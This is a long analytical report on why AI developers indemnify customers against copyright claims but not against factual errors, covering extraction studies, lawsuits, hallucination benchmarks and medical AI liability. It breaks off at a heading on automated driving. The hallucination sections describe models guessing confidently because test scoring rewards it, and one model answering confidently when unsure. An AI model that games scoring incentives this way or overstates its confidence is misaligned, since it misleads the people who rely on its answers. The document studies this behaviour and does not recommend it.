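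Cooper (2026), who also worked on the book-extraction study, calls that measurement invalid in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, for two main reasons. First, the measure counts any run of five words that appears anywhere in the book, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt. Many novels contain "closed the door behind him", and researchers normally want a match of about 37 words before they infer memorisation. Second, the summaries supplied names, events and sometimes exact phrases, which a capable model could reassemble. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the measure gave coverage of 20–51% although no matching passage found was longer than 20 words.

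The objections are convincing against the headline figure, particularly because the study did not repeat the test on books too new for the models to have seen. But they do not refute the whole finding. The longest single passage ran to about 460 words, far too long to be a coincidence, and Cooper thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could expose a great deal of hidden memorisation.

A customer could therefore weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. A publisher that fine-tuned an OpenAI model on its own backlist would have the right to use those files, so OpenAI's exclusion for fine-tuning data would not apply. If the model then reproduced a page from another publisher's novel, OpenAI might have to pay for copying that its tests of the original model had not revealed.

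### What the customer should have known

Someone who types the first line of *Harry Potter* and asks for the rest knows where the text comes from. Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse to cover customers who knew, or should have known, that they would infringe. So a publisher that extracted the novel and printed it would itself have to pay J. K. Rowling.

This carve-out removes most of the copying in the extraction experiments from the cost of the indemnity. Let *s* be the share of requests that are deliberate attempts to copy, *f_o* the failure rate in ordinary use and *f_d* the rate when someone is trying. The overall rate of copying is

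(1 − *s*) · *f_o* + *s* · *f_d*

but the developer indemnifies customers only for the first term. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is a deliberate attempt, that half of these succeed, and that ordinary requests produce a copy 1 time in 10,000. The first two figures are invented. Deliberate requests would then account for about five of every six copies and would add nothing to what the developer owed its customers.

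A developer could therefore know that its model had memorised most of a famous novel and still expect the output indemnity to be cheap, if it knew that innocent customers would rarely receive a long passage. The carve-out does not protect the developer if the novelist sues it directly, because the novelist never agreed to the contract.

### The $1.5 billion settlement

The best-known payment by an AI developer was over how it acquired books. Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. The following summer, Judge William Alsup found that training chatbots on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully taken millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to the Associated Press article *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).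 The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each.

No customer was a defendant, so Anthropic would have owed the same amount even if it had never indemnified anyone. The payment also did not compensate these authors for anything Claude had written. Ahmed and colleagues note that neither they nor the authors in a similar case against Meta had produced compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books.

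The settlement still gives a sense of scale. It would cover 375 judgments of $4 million, the publisher's hypothetical loss in the earlier comparison of contracts. A developer that faces direct claims this large may see an occasional lawsuit against a customer as a minor added expense.

### Song lyrics in Munich

In a German case that did concern output, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine songs whose lyrics ChatGPT could reproduce, sometimes with small changes. GEMA's prompts were as simple as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos", a German hit. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), OpenAI argued that the user creates the output and is therefore responsible for it. OpenAI had made a similar argument to the US Copyright Office two years earlier.

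The court disagreed and ruled on 11 November 2025 that memorised lyrics are copies inside the model itself, as *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports. German law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, but the court held that this did not cover memorisation during training. It also held OpenAI liable for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, because OpenAI controlled the process. A user who "provoked" an output could take over that control, but simple prompts like GEMA's were not enough.

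Under the court's test, a developer could be liable for output that its carve-out excludes from the indemnity. Suppose a card company asked ChatGPT for the chorus of "Atemlos" and printed it. By the Munich court's reasoning, OpenAI would be liable to the songwriter for producing the text. But the card company should have known that a hit song was protected, so OpenAI could refuse to pay what the card company owed for printing it.

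A vaguer request would be harder to judge. If the company asked for a German birthday song, it might receive "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist", another of the nine, and assume the song was traditional. Its lawyers could argue that it had no reason to be suspicious, and OpenAI's could reply that a professional publisher should have searched for the first line.

The court ruled against OpenAI on copying but rejected GEMA's claim that ChatGPT violated the original authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. That rejection concerned a single claim under German law and would not settle a defamation case.

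The Munich ruling is not final. Preiss and Hersey (2025) reported that OpenAI decided to appeal, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before the higher court. The amount of damages is a matter for later proceedings.

In the summer of 2026 the same regional court ordered the music generator Suno to pay damages in another case brought by GEMA (Rath, 2026, *Klage der Gema*). The court found Suno liable for training, memorisation and output. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges heard about academic research on recovering training data from models, and contradicted an English court's ruling in Getty Images' case against Stability AI. Extraction experiments can help a rights holder win against a developer, even though a customer who ran the same experiments would have no indemnity.

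### The American suits against OpenAI and Microsoft

The main American cases, including the 2023 suits by the Authors Guild and The New York Times, are still undecided. In April 2025, a dozen similar cases were combined before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026, the two sides asked Stein to decide without a trial whether training on books and news articles is fair use, an exception that permits some copying without a licence. Stein allowed 56 outside briefs on 6 November, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). Sag (2026) says in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that Stein's ruling will be the first anywhere on news publishers' claims.

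The Authors Guild (2026) accuses both OpenAI and Microsoft of pirating books and copying them for training. Microsoft resembles a customer in that it builds products on OpenAI's models, but it is being sued for more than using them.

The evidence in the authors' case shows the same gap between deliberate and ordinary use. Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026) reports that an expert for the authors obtained 437 verbatim passages from 43 of 212 books, whereas logs from Microsoft's Copilot contained none from 202 titles. The expert was looking for copies and most Copilot users presumably were not, so the logs are better evidence about the cost of an indemnity. But Copilot had Microsoft's safeguards in place, so the logs don't show whether the model rarely copies books or a filter catches the copies.

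### The record of claims

There appears to be no public case in which a rights holder sued a business customer over a model's output and the developer paid under its indemnity. Nobody outside the companies can say what the output indemnities have cost.

A customer who receives a letter threatening legal action can pass it to the developer, which can settle confidentially. A lawsuit is harder to hide, but the court file may not show who paid the lawyers. The lack of public cases is therefore decent evidence that customers are not losing many copyright trials over AI output, but much weaker evidence that developers have paid nothing.

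An outsider can't infer much from the absence of public lawsuits without knowing how many claims end privately. The invented figures in the first cost table implied 0.0001 claims a year for each customer, so a developer with 100,000 such customers would expect 10 claims a year, or 30 in three years. If one claim in ten became a public lawsuit, there would be three lawsuits on average over that period, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. If only one in a hundred did, that chance would be about 74%.

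Even a true absence of claims would not show that copying is rare. Rights holders may not notice the copies, or may prefer to sue the developer, which has more money and can stop the copying at its source. Some customers may also have settled small claims themselves because they doubted they met the conditions for cover.

GitHub extended its indemnity to unreleased features in 2025, and Microsoft no longer excludes every customer who edits the output. These changes are some evidence that the indemnities have cost the developers little. Companies paying large claims would have had good reason to tighten their terms, although competition might have stopped them.

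### Rare copying or a lawsuit they would face anyway

The results from ordinary use fit the explanation that developers covered copying because they knew it was rare. The timing supports this explanation less well. GitHub had studied its coding tool before it offered an indemnity, but Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic extended the promise to chat models before anyone had published a comparable study of them. They may have had private results, since they could search their own users' conversations. They could also have relied on a reasonable guess that few people would unintentionally ask a model for the text of a novel.

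Developers do publish results from one standard test of memorisation, which gives a model about 37 words from its training data and checks whether it produces the next 37 exactly. Ahmed and colleagues cite reports by Google on Gemini and by Meta on Llama 3 that use it. Google indemnifies Gemini's business customers, but Meta's licence for Llama 4 offers users no indemnity, so measuring memorisation is evidently not enough to make a developer offer one.

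Alternatively, developers may have given up little by offering indemnities, because rights holders would sue them anyway. The defendants in the cases above were Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Suno, and WSGR would expect software sellers in general to be the ones sued. Runtime's *AI vendors promised indemnification against copyright lawsuits* reports that the sellers described the promises as largely an extension of their usual terms for business customers.

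This works well for claims about training, which concern the developer's own conduct, but less well for a copied paragraph in a customer's book. The damages could depend on how many copies the customer sold, and in some countries a court might hold the customer alone responsible. If OpenAI believed what it told the Copyright Office and the Munich court about users' responsibility, its output indemnity gave customers protection it did not otherwise owe them.

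A recent American decision may have made that gift larger. In *Cox v. Sony*, the Supreme Court threw out a billion-dollar verdict against an internet provider whose subscribers had pirated music. Ho (2026), in a blog post for companies' lawyers, explains that knowing about users' infringement is no longer enough to make a company liable for it, and that the company is liable only if it encourages the infringement or runs a service designed for it. The operator of a Chinese video generator has already cited the ruling in asking a court to dismiss a case brought by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros.

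If courts apply *Cox* to AI, rights holders will have more reason to sue customers, and developers that indemnify those customers will be accepting liability they might have escaped. A developer that offered cover only because it expected to be liable anyway should then want to withdraw it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms from November 2026, more than six months after the ruling, still include uncapped output indemnities. The companies may be keeping them because of competition, and courts may yet decide that *Cox* does not protect a company whose own model makes the copy. But both companies would be taking a considerable risk if they expected many claims from ordinary customers.

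## Factual error: measured, disclosed and not covered

Developers publish much more about how often their models are wrong than about how often they copy. Many of the figures appear in system cards, the documents on testing and safety that accompany a new model, and independent testers publish their own. A customer can find an error rate for most leading models, but rarely for the task they have in mind.

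### How testers count errors

The simplest tests consist of short questions with one right answer, and each reply is graded as right, wrong or declined. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of its models on one such test, SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, was right 24% of the time, wrong 75% and declined to answer 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini was right 22% of the time, wrong 26% and declined 52%. A buyer who looked only at the share of right answers would choose the older model, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

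Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an independent test from October 2026, measures factual recall in fields such as law, health and business. It reports the share of right answers and a net score, the share right minus the share wrong. The first two rows of the table are calculated from these scores. The third comes from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of a system card that Anthropic published in April 2026.

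| Model | Task | Wrong | Declined, unsure or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, asked in 12 languages | 12% | 55% |

Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly and Gemini 4 Carbon about 59%, so Fable 5.1 is the better choice for a customer whom wrong answers don't harm. But Gemini 4 Carbon is better if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, not among all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%.

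These questions are hard, and ordinary use produces fewer errors. Aigazine reports OpenAI's results for GPT-5.2 Thinking on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, where 0.8% of claims were wrong and 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. A contract that covered errors would have to define failure as either a wrong claim or a response with a major error. At the 0.8% rate, a market report with 200 claims would contain 1.6 errors on average and, if errors were independent, would have an 80% chance of containing at least one.

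The 5.8% rate for major errors is roughly 580 times the rate at which Aerni and colleagues found copied strings of 1,000 characters, though the models and prompts differed. Errors are still very probably much more common than long copied passages, as assumed in the invented cost table at the start.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a harder test based on conversations in which people had reported a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI checks whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the reported one. It warns that error rates on this test should be much higher than in everyday use. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% for Sol to 4.2% for Astra.

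Developers also disclose unflattering results. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a "surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. In September Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and so gave more correct and more incorrect answers.

Developers therefore know a good deal about error in general, but they usually don't know the error rate for a particular customer's work. OpenAI can measure Astra's errors on conversations that users have complained about, but the results are of little use for estimating how often it would get a drug name wrong in one hospital's discharge letters.

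### Why models guess

Developers also have a fairly good account of why the errors happen. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces them to two stages of development. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces false statements even if every sentence in the collection is true. They compare writing true statements with an apparently easier task, in which someone sees a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones and has to label each. Let *m* be the share of statements that the model would mislabel, *v* the number of acceptable replies to a question and *w* the number of plausible wrong ones. Then, roughly,

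error rate ≥ 2*m* − *v*/*w* − *δ*

where *δ* measures how far the model's confidence departs from the real frequencies in its training text. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small. If someone asks for a stranger's birthday, there are two acceptable replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so *v*/*w* is about 0.5%. A model that would mislabel 10% of statements about birthdays, with a *δ* of 1%, must then give a false birthday at least 18.5% of the time.

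The proof also predicts which facts a model will get wrong. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get the capital of France wrong, because that fact appears many thousands of times.

In the second stage, developers train the model further to be accurate and helpful. Kalai and colleagues argue that these errors nonetheless persist because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point it could not get by declining to answer. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their test scores, so they end up favouring the version that guesses.

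A penalty for wrong answers would change this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *L* points and declining earns 0. A model that is right with probability *p* gains on average by answering only if

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) > 0, that is, if *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

With no penalty for wrong answers, a model should always guess. With a penalty of 3, it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, and with a penalty of 9, only when it is more than 90% sure.

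Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using four leading models and the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. In their simple mitigation, the model answers each question twice, compares the answers and declines if they conflict. The table shows the effect, calculated from their published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
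|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors in three of the models and a third in the fourth. But it lowered the share of right answers, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. When the researchers instead stated the scoring rule in each question, the check improved every model's score, even under a rule with no penalty. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than they would have scored by declining every question.

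Later work mostly supports the point about scoring. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examines four benchmarks and finds that none rewards a model for declining to answer. It adds that the incentive to guess is strongest in multiple-choice tests, where a random guess has a fair chance of being right, and weaker where the model must write its own answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that this scoring favours guessing but lists other causes of overconfidence, including training that rewards a confident tone whether or not the answer is right. If that is correct, new scoring rules would not fully solve the problem.

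*Innovation* (2026) makes a more basic criticism, pointing out that the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, which the 2025 proof extends, has no independent idea of truth. It counts a statement as a fact if it belongs to the kind of text the model learns from, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks. By that definition, a model that repeats an outdated Wikipedia article is not hallucinating, though a customer who relied on the outdated information would call it an error.

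*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving models a moderate reward for answering "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without badly harming performance, particularly in larger models.

A promise to pay for errors would act like the penalty *L*. If a developer earned 10 cents for a right answer and owed $10 for a wrong one, *L* would be 100, and its model should answer only when it was more than 99% sure. Customers would get fewer false answers but many more refusals, including on questions the model would have answered correctly. Some customers would pay for such a model, but it would be useless to a novelist who wants ideas for a plot.

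### Whether error could be covered

The high error rate gives developers one reason not to cover error, but four features of error would make it hard to cover even at a lower rate. To see how much each matters, suppose an accounting firm uses a model only to copy totals from scanned invoices into a ledger.

In general use, the loss from a wrong answer depends on what the customer does with it, which the developer can't see. For the invoice tool, the contract can specify both the task and the payment. The developer might owe $5 for each wrong total, regardless of the customer's actual loss. At an error rate of 0.8%, this would cost an average of 4 cents per total, which the developer could add to the price.

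Much of the loss is also the customer's own, which calls for a warranty rather than an indemnity, but the $5 promise is a warranty. Defamation involves an outside claimant, so the lack of one doesn't explain why developers exclude it.

More seriously, one flaw can hit many customers at once. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a $20,000 loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the developer can expect to pay about $2 million and will rarely pay more than $2.6 million. If they all come from a single flaw, such as an update that misreads decimal commas, the developer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $200 million in the other. The average is the same, but the second risk could ruin a small developer. A yearly cap on all payments would limit that risk, but it would leave firms partly uncovered in the year they most needed the money. One court ruling could cause similarly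 widespread losses from copying, yet Anthropic and OpenAI cover those losses without a cap.

The best reason for treating factual error differently from copying is that there is usually no reference text to check against. A copying filter can search an index of existing works, but nobody has an index of all true statements. The invoice tool is an exception, because its output can be checked against the scanned invoice. In a harder example, another Artificial Analysis test checks legal documents written by AI agents against the source documents for each task, and gives no credit to any that contain a material hallucination. This check could support a promise that a summary matches its sources, but not that the sources are right.

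These obstacles rule out a general promise of accuracy much more clearly than a narrow one. According to Terms.Law's *AI Vendor Contracts*, a memo by the California lawyer Sergei Tokmakov, some sellers of AI now indemnify customers for hallucinations. They usually require safeguards, such as human review before publication, and cap what they will pay. Tokmakov asks for a cap of three to five times the customer's annual fees. The memo names no sellers and gives no figures for how many offer these terms, so it is weak evidence of how common they are, but it suggests that lawyers can write them.

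Tokmakov also recommends a clause in which the seller confirms that it has disclosed every material pattern of hallucination it knows about. This would probably cost a developer less than covering the errors themselves, since the developer would pay only if it had concealed a pattern. It would also distinguish a developer that has looked for errors and found them from one that has merely disclaimed them.

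The company that builds the invoice tool may be better placed than the model's developer to offer the $5 warranty. It knows what the tool is for, can measure its errors on real invoices and can send doubtful invoices to a clerk. Under George Priest's theory, that company would bear the loss. But this does not help explain the terms on which developers sell their own specialised products.

### Health and finance

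OpenAI sells ChatGPT for Healthcare to medical organisations. In its service terms, it tells users to "always verify the information" and to exercise their own judgment about patients rather than rely mainly on the output. It also forbids using the product to analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. In a separate clause covering all its services, OpenAI states that they "are not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition".

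The terms for its financial products similarly state that data and output may be "inaccurate, delayed, or outdated", and leave the customer responsible for any decision. An investment adviser who pays for a specialised tool therefore has no more protection against a wrong figure than a business using the general model.

OpenAI has tested its models in these fields. It scored GPT-6 Astra at 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a test of performance and safety in clinicians' work, up from 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol after adjusting for answer length. The score is not an error rate, because an answer can lose points by omitting something useful. A developer could reasonably decide not to insure clinical advice based on that score.

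The output indemnity includes ChatGPT for Healthcare, so OpenAI would normally defend a hospital whose leaflet copied a textbook, but it would not have to defend one whose leaflet gave a patient the wrong dose. Two of the four obstacles are largely absent here, because a patient's claim is a third-party claim and there would often be an official drug label to compare the dose with. The potential size of the claims and the doctor's ability to check the leaflet better explain the exclusion.

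### Lawsuits over false answers

Courts have so far given developers little reason to expect to pay for errors. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on the airline's website chatbot, which said that travellers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow this. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

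Air Canada argued that the customer could have found the right policy through a link in the chatbot's answer. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another. It also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. No developer was a party to the case, and Air Canada gave no information about the technology behind the chatbot. If the chatbot had used a model supplied under one of today's standard contracts, the developer's output indemnity would not have covered the claim.

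Terms.Law draws a similar lesson from *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a court penalised lawyers for filing a brief with invented cases. The case did not lead to a lawsuit against the developer.

Warnings worked better for OpenAI than they had for the airline. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and received a false statement that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and the journalist's own doubts. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that the statement had harmed him.

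The journalist never published the accusation, so the ruling would do little to protect a publisher that printed one. A book's readers don't see ChatGPT's warnings. A developer's instruction to check output can therefore help protect the developer if the defamed person sues, while a business that ignored the instruction could still be liable. This would give developers a reason to keep their disclaimers even if their models became much more accurate.

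Other plaintiffs have stronger facts. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 because an AI summary in Google's search results falsely said the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. The company says it lost customers as a result, so unlike Walters, it can argue that people believed the statement and that it caused harm.

The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely said that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol. They settled that August, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI. In October he sued Google over false accusations of sexual assault and other crimes. Google replied that most of the statements came from its older chatbot, Bard, that it had dealt with the problem in 2023, and that hallucination was a well-known issue that it disclosed. Disclosure helps Google here, but it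 may also help a plaintiff show that the company knew of the risk.

American law also leaves open whether developers can rely on Section 230, a statute that protects online services from liability for content that others provide. The statute would protect developers only if a court treated a model's output as someone else's content. Terms.Law advises companies not to depend on this protection.

State attorneys general have instead accused OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more states sued on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states also allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The disclaimer of accuracy in ChatGPT's terms of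 use doesn't bind the states, because they have not agreed to those terms, but OpenAI can still cite its warnings as evidence that it did not mislead anyone.

These cases fit the idea that developers cover the harms they expect to be liable for anyway. The Munich court held OpenAI itself liable for copied lyrics, while the Georgia court ruled in OpenAI's favour over a false accusation. But both rulings came well after the developers wrote their indemnities, and a win for Wolf River could narrow the difference between liability for copying and liability for false statements.

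### What sellers cannot disclaim in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will limit what a disclaimer can do. It applies to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Axios expects it to make compensation for defective commercial AI software easier to get. An injured person must show a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link in some technically complex cases.

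A manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude or limit this liability towards the injured person. Warnings alone don't make an otherwise defective product safe. If a defective medical chatbot injured a patient in Lyon, neither an "as is" clause nor a cap of twelve months' fees would defeat the patient's claim. The patient could sue the company that made the chatbot and, if the model was the defective part, the model's developer. The two companies could still agree by contract which of them would ultimately pay.

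The directive leaves out most of the losses that worry business customers. It compensates individuals for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, data used professionally, harm to a person's reputation and purely financial loss. It would not compensate the publisher that printed Easter in the wrong week or an investor who lost money through a false share price.

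Even for injuries, it is unclear how far the directive covers false answers. Its preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's top court ruled under the previous directive in the *Krone* case, in which an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader suffered a reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's wrong dose is also information. An injured patient could reply that software generated the dose and that the new directive covers software. The patient seems to have the better argument, particularly if the chatbot was sold for medical use, but no court has yet applied the new rules.

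### Investment without a promise

Developers have invested in accuracy without promising to pay for errors. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's May 2026 statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on high-stakes medical, legal and financial prompts. The library cautions that such figures depend heavily on the choice of prompts and that OpenAI ran the test itself.

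Independent results are similar. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. The best score later rose to 33, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and to 54 by October 2026, after the testers had removed questions that had become too easy. Models scored almost the same on private questions as on public ones, so developers had probably not just trained them on the answers.

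Competition for users is the most likely cause. People notice a wrong date or an invented court case, and can switch to another model. They seldom notice copying, so competition gives developers less reason to prevent it, and an indemnity could make more difference. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* describes a public page where OpenAI reports hallucination rates between launches. OpenAI probably wouldn't volunteer these rates if customers didn't care about them.

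The law may have added some pressure to reduce errors. The Georgia court considered OpenAI's efforts to do so when it found no negligence, so a developer that did nothing would be in a weaker position. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted by Axios, thinks negligence law could encourage better testing of AI, much as it has in computer security. But damages for false output have been too rare to explain improvements on this scale.

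Competition does not always reduce errors, because it also rewards a higher share of right answers. The comparison between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 suggests that a developer can raise that share by letting its model guess. If indemnities covered factual errors, each wrong answer would be expensive for the developer, which would favour models that decline to answer rather than guess. The present contracts give Google no such advantage for Gemini 4 Carbon, although it gave about a fifth as many wrong answers as Fable 5.1 in the October test.

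## Developers that accept liability for wrong output: eye screening and automated driving

Two makers of AI systems have said they will take responsibility for their systems' errors. Digital Diagnostics says it assumes liability for its software, which diagnoses an eye disease without a doctor reading the image. Mercedes-Benz said in 2022 that it would take responsibility for crashes caused by Drive Pilot, an automated driving system that let drivers look away from the road. Both companies accepted the kind of risk that language-model developers refuse, though neither product is a language model.

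### A diagnosis without a doctor

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors find it too late. Fewer than half of patients with diabetes get eye exams as often as recommended. LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, lets an ordinary clinic do the exam. A staff member photographs each eye twice, and the software checks whether the pictures are good enough. It then reports whether the patient has "more than mild" disease and so needs a specialist.

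The company tested the software in 2017 at ten primary care clinics, on 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the design. The staff who took the pictures had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded these without seeing the software's answers. An outside firm kept the software locked throughout, so the company couldn't adjust it.

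For 819 people, the trial produced both a result from the software and a grade from the experts.

| | Experts found more than mild disease | Experts found mild disease or none |
|---|---|---|
| Software reported disease | 173 | 65 |
| Software reported no disease | 25 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, the sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the software detected) was 87.2%, and the specificity (the share of the others it correctly cleared) was 90.7%. Both exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the company had discussed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The formal test was less strict, requiring only that the results rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. Another 40 people had no complete expert grade. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The company paid for the trial and its founder,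 Michael Abràmoff, led the paper, but the locked software and the independent graders are good protection against bias.

The software was therefore wrong about 90 of 819 people, or 11%. OpenAI covers none of GPT-5.2 Thinking's errors, despite the model's 0.8% rate of wrong claims on everyday prompts. The two figures measure different things, but a seller evidently doesn't need a very low failure rate to accept liability.

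Accepting liability is easier because most of the errors were not disastrous. The software detected 37 of the 38 people whose disease threatened their sight. A patient it wrongly refers sees a specialist, who finds nothing to treat, and a patient it wrongly clears should have another exam a year later. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists found only 33%, 34% or 73% of cases by the same standard, and a lawyer could use those results to defend the software.

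A measured rate also lets the company price the risk. The software missed disease in about 3% of the people tested. Suppose that one miss in 3,000 led to a claim and that the average claim cost $500,000. The cover would then cost $5 an exam, compared with the $55 that public insurance in the United States paid for the exam in 2021. The claim rate and average cost are invented, but malpractice insurers probably have records of claims against doctors for missed eye disease from which to estimate real ones.

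An almost identical version had earlier reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, missing 3% of cases. In the trial's clinics the share of missed cases was 13%, partly because novices took the photographs and partly because the experts had better images to compare them with. A company that had priced its liability from the laboratory figure would have expected less than a quarter of the misses that occurred. Most published error rates for language models resemble the laboratory figure, because testers choose the questions.

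### What Digital Diagnostics has promised

Digital Diagnostics' clearest dated statement on liability is from 2021, when Abramoff, Mortensen and Tava wrote in *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence* that because the system is fully autonomous, the company "assumes liability for the performance of the AI". They thought that saying so helped physicians accept the system. In an undated sales overview, Digital Diagnostics makes the same promise and calls it unique. *Introducing Artificial Intelligence Training in Medical Education* adds that an autonomous system for detecting diabetic retinopathy carries malpractice and liability insurance.

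The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, says all developers of autonomous clinical AI "must accept this liability", both by holding suitable insurance and in their agreements with users. The policy dates from 2019, and its text appears in the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026). The AMA reasons that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent the harm, which is close to George Priest's theory of warranties. This also suits doctors, who might otherwise have to pay. The AMA cannot compel companies to follow its policy. Abràmoff says in Robeznieks's *4 essentials to develop a successful health care AI solution* that the company took the same position before the AMA did.

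It is harder to establish whether the promise is in a contract. A review, *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, says the manufacturer assumes "contractual liability" and calls the arrangement exceptional, but quotes no clause. Digital Diagnostics does not appear to publish its customer contract, so an outsider can't tell whether the promise has a cap, covers legal defence costs, or lapses if a clinic misuses the camera.

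The wording could matter a great deal to a patient's doctor. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023), which Abràmoff co-wrote, discusses contracts in which the developer agrees that its system will perform to a specification, such as the one the FDA cleared. The developer breaches the contract if the system falls short. The paper adds that a developer might cap its liability, buy insurance, or have the hospital indemnify it for the hospital's own mistakes.

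Suppose a clinic uses the software to examine 200 people who have the disease, and it misses 26 of them, which matches its specified sensitivity of 87%. If one of the 26 loses their sight and sues the clinic, a warranty of performance would not cover the claim, because the product worked as described. The clinic would need an indemnity for misdiagnosis, which the AMA asks for in its policy. "Liability for the performance of the AI" could mean either the warranty or the indemnity.

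The narrow task also limits what the company is liable for. In the trial, the software did not flag six people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, because its developers had not designed it to look for glaucoma. A specialist examining the same eyes might have noticed the enlargement.

### Drive Pilot in a traffic jam

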